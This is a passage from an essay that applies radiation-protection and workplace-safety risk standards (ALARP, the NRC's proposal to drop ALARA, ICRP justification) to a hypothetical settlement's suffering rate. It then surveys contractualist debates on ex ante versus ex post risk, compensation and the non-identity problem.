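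The Court of Appeal decided the case in 1949, and Lord Justice Asquith explained what the phrase meant. According to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a digest of the judgment, he held that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may refuse the precaution only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, so he must still take it if the sacrifice only somewhat outweighs the risk. *Edwards vs National Coal Board 1949*, a post on a safety professionals' forum, reports that the House of Lords left out the word "grossly" in a similar case in 1954, but HSE and ONR have kept it.

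To apply the test, an owner estimates the harm a further precaution would avert, puts a monetary value on that harm and compares it with the precaution's cost. The calculation needs an official price for preventing a death. The NRC uses $5,200, in 2014 dollars, for each person-rem of radiation averted. A person-rem is a radiation dose of one rem to one person, or a thousandth of a rem to each of a thousand people. The agency puts the risk of fatal cancer at about 5 in 10,000 per rem, so the price comes to roughly $10.4 million per death prevented.

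In the factory with 50 workers, each worker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying there in any year. An automatic cut-off for the machinery would halve that risk and last 20 years, averting 0.0025 deaths a year, or 0.05 over its life. Valuing each death averted at $10.4 million, the cut-off is worth $520,000. If it costs $300,000, the owner must fit it. If it costs $1 million, the owner probably still has to, because about twice the benefit is hardly a gross disproportion. If it costs $50 million, nearly a hundred times the benefit, the owner can refuse. Asquith's test doesn't specify the ratio, between two and a hundred, at which the owner may start to refuse.

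### The American proposal to drop ALARA

American radiation law has imposed a similar duty for about 50 years. Licensed users of radioactive materials must keep doses below fixed limits and also "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The duty follows from the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose and that no dose is entirely safe. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider the model and the duty. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA. The department rewrote its rules in 2025 without a public rulemaking, according to *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026).

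On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed to remove ALARA from its own rules and keep the annual limits of 5 rem for workers and 0.1 rem for the public. The proposal is not yet final. Comments closed on 31 August, and the NRC planned to issue the final rule on 17 February 2027, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which is based on the agency's published schedule. The agency's first major change to reactor regulations under the same order, finalised in October, concerns test data from government demonstration reactors (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026).

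The NRC would replace ALARA with a "graded approach", in which specific duties begin at specific doses. A licensee must train workers expected to receive more than 0.1 rem a year and monitor those expected to receive more than 0.5 rem. For the public, the agency's planned guidance would let a licensee ignore projected doses below a quarter of the limit and compare costs with benefits above that. A licensee could decline any precaution that cost more than $5,200 per person-rem, so long as doses stayed within the limits. This is a break-even test, whereas the ALARP test favours safety. Under the planned guidance, the factory owner could refuse the $1 million cut-off.

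The NRC's main complaint is that ALARA has no clear stopping point. It says companies came to feel that they had to adopt any available way of reducing doses, however little it achieved, and many spent far more than $5,200 per person-rem. Inspectors could also enforce such a vague duty inconsistently. The NRC adds that excessive caution may do more harm than the doses themselves, by holding back nuclear power. In *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era*, its chairman, Nieh, objects to an "open-ended expectation" that exposure should always fall further. Zhang reports that the American Nuclear Society had likewise complained that a duty to balance costs and benefits had become a practice of minimising doses.

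Critics reply that the NRC has dropped the duty to reduce doses below the limit while keeping the linear model, on which every such reduction still prevents some cancers. The NRC reaffirmed that model because it found no suitable alternative. The Union of Concerned Scientists sees no technical or practical basis for the change. The limits also leave a good deal of risk. By the NRC's estimate, which it calls conservative, 70 years at the public limit would add 0.35 percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer. If ten million people all lived at that limit for 70 years, about 35,000 more of them would die of cancer. Actual doses are far smaller. Studies of 412 facilities found that most exposed nobody to more than a hundredth of the limit through the air. Critics still worry that doses will rise gradually once the duty has gone, but the agency expects its remaining rules and the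 industry's habits to prevent that.

Two radiation specialists interviewed for Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) had mixed views. Amir Bahadori of Kansas State University agreed that people had "consistently misinterpreted" ALARA but called the expected savings "quite small". Nicole Martinez of Clemson University favoured a graded approach but suspected that some of the changes would replace one kind of subjectivity with another. She also feared that employers might reward workers for taking higher doses.

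The NRC expects the change to save industry, states and itself only about $10.5 million a year, roughly the value it places on preventing one death. If the change led to 2,000 extra person-rem a year, for example because 20,000 workers each received an extra tenth of a rem, the added cancer risk would cancel the savings by the NRC's own valuation. This comparison leaves out benefits that the agency could not quantify, such as faster construction of new reactors, and the risk at low doses may be smaller than the linear model implies. But the case for the change rests much more on those unquantified benefits than on the savings the agency calculated.

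The NRC also considered relying on the limits alone, an approach it calls "go/no-go", and decided that the science did not support it. Radiation burns to the skin occur only above a certain dose, so a limit set below that dose prevents them altogether. Nobody has found such a threshold for cancer. A suffering rate is like the cancer risk, because any limit above zero leaves some people in severe suffering. If founders adopt a limit without a duty to go lower, they cannot justify failing to protect a victim when doing so would have cost a few dollars.

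The NRC's complaint about stopping points also applies to the settlement. A founder who favors growth could fear that opponents would use an open-ended duty to delay the settlement forever by always proposing one more study. The founders could address this by agreeing beforehand on the ratio of cost to benefit that counts as grossly disproportionate, say ten to one.

### Precautions for a settlement

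The founders can apply the test to medical screening, better pain treatment or stronger protection against abuse. If one case of severe suffering again counts as one death, each case they prevent is worth $10.4 million.

At a rate of one in a million, the duty to go lower justifies very little spending per person. Removing a settler's entire risk is worth $10.40, so even at a ten-to-one ratio the founders would have to pay at most $104 per settler for a whole lifetime. But if the settlers had the American suicide rate of 1.6 per cent, and the founders counted each suicide as a case of severe suffering, removing the risk would be worth about $166,000 per settler before applying any such ratio. The duty would therefore have the greatest effect on founders who start far above the limit and little on those who already meet it.

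By contrast, precautions with a fixed cost become easier to justify as the population grows. Suppose a $500 million research programme would find a way to halve the rate. Among ten million settlers it would prevent five cases, worth $52 million, so the founders might be able to refuse it because it would cost nearly ten times its value. Among ten billion people it would prevent 5,000 cases, worth $52 billion, and refusing it would be indefensible. The ALARP test therefore requires founders of larger populations to do more to reduce the rate, without a separate formula that tightens the limit as numbers grow.

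The price is open to doubt. The NRC derives it partly from what society is willing to pay for small reductions in the risk of death. Nobody can ask the settlers what they would pay, and the people whose choices the figure is based on were considering death, not decades of agony. Someone who thinks severe suffering is much worse than death should use a higher price, which proportionally raises the spending the test requires.

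### Creating fewer people, or none

Under radiation protection's principle of optimisation, as the NRC sets it out from international standards, the likelihood of exposure, the size of the dose and the number of people exposed should all be as low as reasonably achievable. A plant manager can reduce the number of people exposed by moving an office further from the reactor, and the staff carry on with their lives in a safer place. The founders can reduce it only by creating fewer settlers.

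Creating half as many settlers would leave the rate at one in a million but cut the expected number of victims from ten to five. Creating none would ensure that there are no victims, which even the most careful design cannot guarantee.

If the founders count only money, time and trouble as sacrifices, not building the settlement requires no sacrifice and saves them money. They would then have to abstain at any rate above zero. The same reasoning would forbid almost everyone to have children, because having none saves money and removes every risk to the child. Asquith did not need to consider such a case because the widow complained that the Coal Board had failed to secure a roadway, and both sides assumed that people would go on mining coal. For the test to permit any new population, something else has to count as a sacrifice, and the obvious candidate is the happy lives that would never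 begin.

### Whether the missing lives are a loss

On the growth-oriented view, the loss is real and very large, because the settlement would contain 9,999,990 lives without severe suffering, nearly all of them good. On the total view, the absence of a good life makes the world worse by as much good as that life would have contained. Parfit's judgement that a future without people would probably be very much worse rests on similar reasoning about a far larger population. Abstaining would give up about a million good lives for each victim it prevented.

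Whether that is grossly disproportionate depends on the trade-off ratio, $R$. Let $r$ be the suffering rate, $N$ the population and $D$ the ratio of cost to benefit that counts as gross. Abstaining prevents $rN$ lives of severe suffering and forgoes $(1-r)N$ other lives. For simplicity, count all of those as good. The founders may then refuse to abstain if

$$(1-r)N > D \times R \times rN, \quad\text{so}\quad r < \frac{1}{1+DR}$$

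The ALARP test, with abstention among the precautions, therefore produces a ceiling on the suffering rate.

| Good lives that balance one life of severe suffering | Highest rate if any excess of cost is enough ($D=1$) | Highest rate if cost must be ten times the benefit ($D=10$) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 101 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in a million |
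| No number is enough | Zero | Zero |

The founders' rate of one in a million passes the stricter version of the test if they think that about 100,000 good lives, or fewer, are enough to balance one terrible one. If each American suicide counts as a life of severe suffering, a population with that rate would pass only for someone who thinks that about six good lives, or fewer, are enough. Most people who are content for others to have children have never had to name a number, and many would probably choose a higher one. They might take this as a reason to reject the stricter version, to define severe suffering more narrowly, or to doubt that parents need to pass a test of this kind at all.

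The population size, $N$, cancels out, as it did in the argument for a fixed rate, so creating half the settlement is never the right answer. Doing so would halve both the loss and the benefit.

Partial abstention makes more sense if the founders can predict who is in danger. Suppose again that all ten victims would come from a group of 10,000 people with the same inherited disease. Not creating that group would prevent all ten cases and forgo 9,990 other lives. That is 999 lives for each victim, a thousandth of the loss from creating nobody. If the founders created 10,000 different people instead, the number of good lives would not fall. But many people would object to a rule that excludes a group when 999 out of every 1,000 of its members would escape severe suffering. A treatment for the disease would avoid this objection, and the ALARP test gives the founders a reason to look for one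 first.

The contrary answer is that abstaining deprives nobody. Workers lose their jobs when a factory closes, but no settler misses out on a life if the founders stay at home. Leaving Pummer's button unpressed, so that happy Eve never exists, wrongs nobody either. On Knutsson's view that adding beings never makes things better in itself, too, the absence of good lives doesn't count as a loss from abstaining. The victims still count in favour of abstaining, so the test requires it unless existing people would lose something by it.

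Existing people would often lose something if the founders created no one, because they may want the settlement as a home for their children, a scientific project or a safeguard against disaster on Earth. Someone who gives no weight to lives that are never created could still count these losses. At $10.4 million a case, preventing ten cases is worth $104 million, so under a ten-to-one ratio the founders could go ahead if abstaining would cost existing people more than about $1 billion. Few suffering-focused people would accept that conclusion. They would say that $10.4 million is far too low, or that it is wrong to gain such benefits through another person's agony.

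The dispute over whether the missing lives are a loss is related to, but separate from, the dispute over whether existence can benefit the person created. Someone can believe that Eve gains nothing by being created and still think the world is better with her in it.

A founder who is unsure which answer is right could give the missing lives less weight. If the founder gives the growth-oriented answer a one-in-ten chance of being correct, the expected loss falls to a tenth. This has the same effect on the table as multiplying the trade-off ratio by ten, so the highest permitted rate also falls about tenfold. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone should average over moral theories as if they were forecasts. A person certain that no number of good lives is enough would still set the permitted rate at zero.

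### Justification before any limit

In radiation protection, whether to act at all is a separate question from whether the dose is within the limit. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations many countries follow, bases its system on three principles: justification, limitation and optimisation. Justification means that a decision that exposes people to radiation must do more good than harm. For example, a toymaker might want to add a speck of radioactive paint to a doll so that its eyes glow. Even if the dose were a thousandth of the limit, the practice would be unacceptable if the glow did too little good to outweigh the tiny risk. Under a risk limit alone, an owner could comply while exposing people for no good reason.

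Under this principle, the settlement's founders would first have to show that creating the population does more good than harm, and only then that their suffering rate is below one in a million. The parties would disagree about the first step. A growth-oriented person would point to nearly ten million good lives. Someone who agrees with Knutsson would count only the benefits to people who already exist and weigh them against ten lives of severe suffering.

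The NRC does not reopen this question for every dose. It regards the principle as satisfied by the laws Congress passed, its own regulations and the licensing process, which are meant to ensure that licensed activities serve the general welfare. Congress decided that the country should have nuclear power, so an engineer designing a shield doesn't have to defend that decision again. In the same way, a public body could decide once whether a settlement of a given kind should exist, with the option of creating no one. The founders would then apply the limit and the ALARP test only to the design, and opponents could not use the duty to reduce the rate below the limit to reargue whether the project should go ahead.

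A weakness of this arrangement is that a general decision in favour of an activity can stay in force when the facts no longer support it, and an agency that treats its licences as proof of justification has little reason to review them. A body that approved the settlement at an expected rate of one in a million would have approved ten lives of severe suffering. If the founders later learned that the true rate was one in a thousand, the settlement would contain 10,000 such lives, and the approval would no longer cover it. The founders would have to seek a new decision before they created anyone else.

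## Justifying a risk to people who already exist

Before founders can borrow a limit on imposed risks, they need a reason why anyone may impose a risk on another person. Philosophers have looked for that reason mainly in cases where the people at risk are already alive, such as children who need a vaccine or farmers who live under a flight path. They disagree about whether to assess those people's complaints ex ante, by each person's prospects beforehand, or ex post, by how people fare in the end.

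### The case for judging beforehand

Smallpox killed about three in ten of the people who caught it. The CDC estimates that the vaccine kills one or two in every million people who receive it for the first time. Suppose ten million people each have a 1 in 100 chance of catching smallpox, and the vaccine protects them fully. An unvaccinated person's risk of dying is 3 in 1,000, and a vaccinated person's is at most 2 in a million, which is 1,500 times lower. Vaccinating everyone would probably kill between 10 and 20 people and save about 30,000. Nobody knows beforehand who the 10 or 20 will be, so each of the ten million has good reason to accept the vaccine.

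This reasoning depends on the risk people face without the vaccine. If a person's chance of catching smallpox is below about 1 in 150,000, the disease is less likely to kill them than a vaccine that kills two in a million. The United States stopped routine vaccination in 1972 because hardly anyone there risked catching smallpox any longer, although the vaccine was no more dangerous than before.

The philosopher Johann Frick developed this kind of reasoning into a theory in "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015). *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) describes Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless officials produce one of three vaccines. The names in the table are descriptive labels.

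| Vaccine | What happens to the children | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysing | All survive, each with one leg permanently paralysed | None |
| Chancy | Each has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance that the vaccine fails | 1,000 |
| Selective | 999,000 survive unharmed; the vaccine is certain to fail for 1,000 children whose names officials know | 1,000 |

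Suppose that for one of the children, Ann, full health is worth 10, life with one paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The paralysing vaccine then gives her an expected value of 8 and the chancy one 9.99. Someone who cared only about Ann would choose the chancy vaccine, even if they thought a paralysed leg only slightly worse than full health. The same holds for every other child, so Frick treats the choice for a million children as a million choices like Ann's. Whatever happened, officials could tell each family that, when they had to decide, the chancy vaccine was the best choice for that child. This is an application of the ex ante Pareto principle, which requires people to choose an option if it gives everyone a higher expected value than any alternative.

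### The complaint of the person who dies

If officials choose the chancy vaccine, about 1,000 children will die, and the chance that none will is negligible. Each of those children could have lived with a paralysed leg if the officials had chosen otherwise. On the ex post view, the officials must justify their choice to those children, whoever they turn out to be.

The objection is strongest within contractualism, the moral theory that T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On this theory, an act is right only if it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may reject a principle only because of what it does to them as individuals, and they cannot add their complaints together. A contractualist may not kill one man to spare ten million people slight discomfort, because none of the ten million has a complaint nearly as strong as his.

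Scanlon originally compared people's complaints ex post. The strongest complaint against the chancy vaccine then comes from a child who dies, and the strongest against the paralysing vaccine comes from a child who loses the use of a leg. Death is worse, so on this approach officials should paralyse one leg of each of a million children.

Many people find that verdict hard to accept. The same reasoning also seems to forbid ordinary life, because anyone an act might kill could veto it. Morgan-Knapp (2015), in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, points out that driving to get a coffee may kill someone, and that even going to sleep carries a tiny risk for others. A sleeper might miss a telemarketer's call, so the telemarketer goes home early and lightning strikes him on the way.

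*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) defends a narrower ex post view, in which the veto applies only to foreseeable harms. Endörfer calls a harm foreseeable if each of *n* people faces a risk of roughly 1/*n*, so that the expected number of victims is one. He also describes the threshold as a probability near one that somebody will be hurt. These tests differ, because with one expected victim the chance that anyone is hurt is only about 63 per cent. If ten million people each face a one-in-a-million risk, the harm is foreseeable on both tests.

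The dispute therefore affects how a limit should change with population size. On the ex ante view, only each person's risk matters, which supports a fixed rate. On the ex post view, population size matters because a one-in-a-million risk to a thousand people will probably hurt nobody, but the same risk to ten million will almost certainly hurt someone. Endörfer's threshold of 1/*n* falls as the population grows, as would a per-person limit that kept the expected number of victims fixed.

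Scanlon has since changed his position, crediting an early version of Frick's article. Aaron James had already described the choice as a dilemma in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012). If contractualists allow complaints based on actual outcomes, they can hardly justify the risks of most public policy, but if they consider only expected outcomes, it is unclear how their advice differs from the ordinary cost-benefit analysis they had hoped to improve on.

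### Does it matter whether anyone knows the victims' names?

Frick's answer to the dilemma relies on the selective vaccine. An ex post contractualist will probably be indifferent between the chancy and selective vaccines, because both leave about 1,000 children dead. Frick thinks this misses the difference between knowing that some child will die and there being a particular child who we know will die. The 1,000 children with the unlucky gene gain nothing from the selective vaccine, and their complaint against it has full strength. Frick would choose the chancy vaccine over the paralysing one, and the paralysing one over the selective one.

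Rüger replies with a variation on the case. Suppose that doctors have tested all the children for the gene, but a computer failure destroys the names before anyone sees them. The selective vaccine will still fail for the same 1,000 children, but as far as anyone knows, each child now has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving unharmed, just as with the chancy vaccine. Frick's reasoning would permit officials to use the selective vaccine, even though the only difference is that the names were lost. Frick accepts a similar result when a test exists but is very expensive. Officials may then tell each child that the vaccine is highly likely to help and that they could not justify the cost of finding out more.

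In Rüger's other, harsher case, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose occupants will survive with disfigurements that reduce the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, a contractualist will tell you to save her, because death is far worse than disfigurement. If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where, each hostage's life has an expected value of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so an ex ante contractualist would let the person in the ordinary box die.

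The verdict also depends on how many hostages there are. With 19 people in heavy glass, the verdict would be to spare the person in the ordinary box, and with 21 it would not, although nobody's injury is any worse. Frick calls this "counting the numbers without aggregating". Rüger thinks it amounts to adding up small harms, which contractualists set out to avoid.

The same arithmetic applies to very small benefits. A one-in-a-million chance of losing an 80-year life shortens a person's life by about 42 minutes in expectation. An ex ante contractualist could therefore allow about ten in ten million people to die so that each of the others gained an hour. Someone with a suffering-focused view would object even more strongly if the ten faced decades of agony.

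One way out is to distinguish objective chance from ignorance. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting a person's complaint only by objective risk. On this view, a lost file would not weaken the complaints of the 1,000 children, since the vaccine was always going to fail for them. Rüger doubts that objective chances of this sort exist, and Frick assumes that all the probabilities in his cases reflect what people know.

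Frick's view also has trouble with large numbers of unidentified victims. In another of his cases, a miner named Jones will die unless rescuers spend money that could instead make the mine safer for 100 future workers, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3 to 1 per cent. Frick would save Jones, who faces certain death and so has a much stronger claim than any of the others, although the safety work would be expected to save two lives. With 1,000 future workers, the expected saving is 20 lives, and Frick concedes that his theory "goes too far" and would also consider the total loss of life. Rüger objects that a theory is not worth much by itself if it has to be supplemented with another whenever it gives the wrong answer. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, similarly concludes that ex ante contractualism captures many intuitions about preventive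 medicine but may be unable to provide a complete ethics of risk.

The ban on adding complaints together is also awkward for ex post contractualists, particularly where suffering is extreme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Derek Parfit's example of a choice between one person suffering agony for a hundred years and a million people suffering it for a hundred years minus a day. If only the strongest complaint counts, it seems we should spare the one person and let the million suffer. A contractualist could answer that complaints this severe are equally strong, and that the number of people affected may then decide the matter.

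### Paying the victims and sharing the benefits

Frick's vaccine cases are easy in one respect, because every child stands to gain from the chancy vaccine. But the people who bear a risk often get nothing from the activity that creates it. Endörfer discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. Ten million people are in the same position, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of being hit by aircraft debris. Debris hits Jeb, and he loses an arm.

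Many ex ante contractualists would permit air travel, because a one-in-a-million risk of injury is a smaller burden than giving up flying. Endörfer asks what they would say is owed to Jeb, a victim who loses an arm. Suppose $500,000 would fully compensate him. The airlines could pay that sum to each victim or pay everyone under the flight paths $0.50 beforehand. Either scheme would have an expected cost of $5 million and be worth $0.50 to each person at risk. If only prospects matter, people who are neutral about risk have no reason to prefer insurance against injury to the $0.50, and a payment of $1 beforehand would be better still. The airlines could then tell Jeb that they had already paid him his dollar, which Endörfer thinks would be callous.

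Endörfer considers several replies, including that people fear risks or are averse to them, and answers that a slightly larger payment beforehand would make up for this. His answer is convincing in theory if people are moderately risk-averse. In practice, most people would want the insurance, and at his illustrative figure of $10,000 per person, the larger payments would cost $100 billion for ten million people. He thinks each payer's share might still be small enough to ignore, but that is hard to believe when the total is 20,000 times the cost of compensating the victims.

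Ex post contractualists can explain more easily why Jeb should get $500,000, because his complaint disappears only if the payment repairs his loss. Compensation also makes their view less restrictive, since they can permit any activity whose victims receive enough compensation. But money cannot compensate the dead, so if the debris killed Jeb and no one would suffer comparably without air travel, Endörfer would forbid air travel unless there were some special justification. He accepts that this is demanding, and suggests that airlines should perhaps not fly over houses. He would still allow ambulances to ignore traffic rules if they killed one person and saved two, since the harms on both sides are then comparable.

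Morgan-Knapp tries to protect people like Jeb without giving up the ex ante view. He imagines a factory whose pollution gives each of a million people a 1 in 500,000 chance of fatal cancer. Two deaths are likely, but if each person can expect to benefit overall, nobody can reasonably object beforehand. If some people bear the risk and others get the benefits, those who can expect to lose may object, even if the total benefit exceeds the total harm. Morgan-Knapp concludes that regulators should permit a risky activity only if it leaves nobody worse off in expectation. They can meet this standard by making the activity safer or by giving some of its benefits to those who would otherwise lose.

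Such a rule could stop almost any industry, because nearly every project makes somebody worse off. Morgan-Knapp illustrates this with his own objection to gas drilling near his home. He would expect to lose from the drilling, but he would lose more if everyone had a similar veto and nobody could extract energy. Sven Ove Hansson therefore judges whole social practices of risk-taking. On his view, people may expose someone to a risk if the practice works to her advantage, she uses those advantages, and she has as much say over her exposure as others in her position can have without destroying the benefits.

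### The person regulators have in mind

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) also judges risks beforehand, but it does so for a "hypothetical person" with a fixed relation to the hazard and an assumed way of life, rather than calculating each neighbour's gains and losses. To set exposure limits for a chemical at work, for example, it may imagine a healthy worker who is there exactly 40 hours a week.

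HSE described three such people around a nuclear site, chosen to have the highest realistic doses. One might be a child who is always in the nearest house. Another eats as much as anyone plausibly could of the local food most affected by the plant's discharges. A third stays at the most dangerous spot throughout an accidental release of radioactive material, in the worst weather. A family living nearby can compare its habits with theirs to see whether its risk is higher or lower.

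The device also prevents an employer from making a dangerous job look safe by replacing workers before any one of them has had much exposure. Inspectors still check whether real people fit the assumed profile, and may demand stricter measures if they do not. HSE applies separate criteria to proposed schools, hospitals and old people's homes, whose occupants are more vulnerable.

HSE does not need to know who the child is. Adler notes that American regulators also identify a person by exposure in their tests, and that who is most exposed may depend on how events turn out. The hypothetical child resembles the "standpoints" that Scanlon's followers use when they ask what someone in a certain position would have reason to reject. HSE can assess a plant before anyone lives nearby, but it still imagines a child who is alive, has a home and could have grown up in it without the plant, and it counts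 only the risk that the plant adds.

### Children who cannot consent

Children often cannot understand a risk, let alone agree to it, so regulators sometimes keep them away from it altogether. Britain's lead regulations of 1998 barred people under 18 from certain work in lead smelting, refining and battery manufacture. HSE lists this among the very few outright bans based on society's concerns, which public consultation on the rules had confirmed.

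A vaccine is easier to justify than medical research that offers the child nothing, because parents can accept the vaccine for the child's own good. When doctors take blood from healthy children to learn what is normal, each child can expect to end up slightly worse off. By Morgan-Knapp's test, the researchers would have to give the child some other benefit or leave the child out.

American federal rules nevertheless allow such research if a review board finds the risk "minimal", parents give permission and children who are old enough agree. A risk is minimal if it is no greater than the risks people ordinarily face in daily life or in routine medical and psychological examinations. The rules allow slightly more risk in studies of the child's own disorder or condition that are likely to produce important knowledge about it.

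In 2005 David Wendler, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, and colleagues estimated the risks of daily life for healthy children. Car trips were the ordinary activity most likely to cause death, with a risk per trip of about 0.06 in a million for children up to 14 and 0.4 in a million for those aged 15 to 19. Sport caused the most injuries. Basketball led to about 1,900 injuries for every million times someone played, including 180 broken bones and 58 permanent disabilities.

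These small risks add up over repeated trips or many children. A young child who makes two car trips a day has a yearly risk of about 44 in a million, which is 44 times HSE's negligible level. A review board that used one session of basketball as its yardstick could approve a study that permanently disabled 58 of every million healthy children who took part, without benefiting any of them.

Critics, including the philosopher Loretta Kopelman, have objected that daily life is too dangerous to serve as a standard. Children ride in cars to get to school and play basketball because they enjoy it, so these risks come with benefits that research does not give them. Wendler has argued that charitable activities suitable for children, in which they take small risks to help others, would be a better comparison.

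Daily life is also more dangerous for some children than for others. If boards used each child's own life as the standard, they could expose children from violent neighbourhoods to more risk than children from safe ones. Using the lives of healthy children in safe surroundings avoids that result, but it does not address the objection that people tolerate ordinary risks for reasons unrelated to research.

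### What the justification relies on

The arguments above rely on four conditions, though few real cases meet all of them.

1. There is a baseline without the activity. The smallpox vaccine was worth its risk only while people would otherwise have been in danger from smallpox, and HSE counts what a plant adds to a neighbour's existing risks.
2. The people at risk share in the benefits. Each vaccinated person gains protection, whereas Jeb gains nothing from air travel unless someone pays him, and the child in a blood study gains nothing at all.
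3. The people at risk consent, or someone can reasonably presume that they would. Officials presume Ann's consent because the chancy vaccine is in her interest. For a child in research, the permission of parents has to make up for the missing benefit, which is one reason the permitted risk is so low.
4. Victims receive compensation. It can repair a lost income and perhaps a lost arm, but never a death. American federal rules do not require researchers to compensate injured children.

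The other three conditions all depend on the baseline. A benefit is an improvement on how someone would have fared without the activity, and people deciding whether to consent compare their prospects with and without it. Endörfer adopts the philosopher Robert Nozick's definition of compensation, by which a payment fully compensates Jeb only if it leaves him no worse off than if the aircraft had never flown.

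## Justifying a risk to people whom the decision creates

Jeb, the farmer under the flight path, would have existed even without aircraft, so the airlines can compare his life with the one he would otherwise have had. No such comparison is possible for a settler who would not have existed without the settlement. This undermines most of the usual reasons for imposing a risk, but the problem does not apply to everyone who will live in the future.

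### Future people who will exist anyway

Parfit (1983), in *Energy policy and the further future*, asked what people alive now owe to those who will live centuries later. He thought it made no difference that a victim does not exist yet. A man who leaves a trap on his land is to blame if it maims a five-year-old ten years later. Parfit also imagined a lazy technician who decides not to check a tank of buried nuclear waste, which leaks two centuries later and kills and injures thousands of people. An inspection would probably not have changed who was born in the meantime, so the same people would have lived and escaped the leak. They therefore have an ordinary complaint against the technician.

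Rules on nuclear waste protect people like these. Sadowitz and Graham record that in 1993 EPA limited the dose from stores of spent nuclear fuel and similar waste to 15 millirem a year, a lifetime cancer risk of about 5 in 10,000. EPA acknowledged that this looked lenient compared with its other programmes, but explained that those programmes count exposure by a single route, while the waste rule counts the dose to the whole body, and that it expected very few people ever to receive the maximum. If one life of severe suffering again counts as one cancer, the same risk would allow 5,000 such lives among ten million settlers. Even this limit, which covers people not yet born, is 500 times looser than the founders' limit of one in a million.

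The waste rule protects whoever lives near the store, much as HSE protects a hypothetical child in the nearest house, so officials do not need to know who that will be. They can safely assume that somebody will live in the area whatever they decide, and that the waste can only make it more dangerous. The settlement, by contrast, will have residents only if the founders build it.

### The non-identity problem

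Many future people who seem to resemble the technician's victims are more like the settlers. Parfit's article also describes a community that chooses between two energy policies. Both are safe for at least two centuries, and the Risky Policy gives a somewhat higher standard of living during that time. The community chooses the Risky Policy, and two centuries later a catastrophe kills and injures thousands.

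This choice, unlike the technician's laziness, affects who is later born. *The Non-Identity Problem* (Parfit, 1984), an extract from *Reasons and Persons*, explains that each person's identity depends on when their parents conceived them. A couple who had conceived a few months later would have had a different child. An energy policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after two centuries the population will be entirely different from the one another policy would have produced. Suppose a woman dies in the catastrophe at 40, after a good life. Under the safe policy she would never have existed, so the Risky Policy was not worse for her. The same is true of every other victim whose life was worth living. If an act can be wrong only by being worse for somebody, the community did nothing wrong, which is very hard to believe.

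Part of the puzzle would disappear if the same person could have had a different origin. Clark Wolf's *Do Future Persons Presently Have Alternate Possible Identities?* defends a looser account of identity, on which the same child could be born either healthy or with a genetic impairment. This would help founders choosing between two designs for a settlement, since a settler could say that the safer design would have been better for her. It would not help them decide whether to found a settlement at all, because on any account of identity, no settler exists if nobody builds the settlement.

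The non-identity problem also has less force against a limit on severe suffering than against a limit on lesser harms. Parfit's reasoning covers only victims whose lives are worth living. A settler with a bad back and a happy life cannot easily say that the founders made things worse for her. But the life of someone like Pummer's Miserable Zeke is bad for him in itself, so his complaint does not depend on a comparison. A life of severe suffering may be like Zeke's. The ten expected victims therefore have a stronger complaint than the thousands of settlers with milder troubles, which is a reason to set the limit on severe suffering.

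Parfit (2017), in *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*, proposed a wider way of comparing outcomes that treats coming to exist with a good life as a benefit. On this view, the safe policy is better because the people who would live under it would gain more than the people who would live under the Risky Policy. The founders can compare designs in the same way. If one design leads to ten lives of severe suffering and an otherwise equally good one leads to five, they should choose the second, even though no settler would exist under both.

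### The regulators' four conditions

The next table compares a settler with a child who receives a vaccine and with someone who will one day live near a waste store.

| Condition | Vaccinated child | Later neighbour of a waste store | Settler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The risk of disease without the vaccine | Life in the same place without the waste | None |
| Share in the benefits | Protection from the disease | Little, since earlier generations used the electricity | Life, which may be no benefit to the victims |
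| Consent | Parents agree for the child's own good | Impossible when the store opens | Impossible before the decision |
| Compensation | Possible for some injuries, not for death | Possible from a fund that earlier generations set up | No alternative life to measure it against |

Frick's argument for the chancy vaccine depends on a baseline. Officials could tell Ann's parents that the chancy vaccine gave her better prospects than the paralysing one. The founders could tell a settler that her life was a very good bet, but they could not name a worse prospect they had saved her from.

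The missing baseline also changes how the benefits reach the victims. A smallpox vaccine benefits even the few people it kills, because before the injection it greatly improved their chances. Whether a settler's prospects were ever good depends on what ruins her life. If a fire leaves her in constant agony at 30, she had excellent prospects for 30 years. If an inherited disease does it, her fate was fixed from conception, as it was for the children whose genes made the selective vaccine useless. She never had only a one-in-a-million chance of a terrible life, and the good lives in the settlement went to other people.

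Nobody can ask the settlers for their consent, so the founders would have to presume it. The most influential account of when people may presume consent comes from Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher who argued in 1999 that having children always raises a moral problem. As Vance summarises it, presuming consent is easiest to justify when the harm is necessary to prevent a greater one, when it is minor, when it is temporary or reversible, and when the person's own values can guide the decision. A rescuer who breaks a drowning man's arm while pulling him out of a river meets most of these conditions, while founders who create a life of agony meet none.

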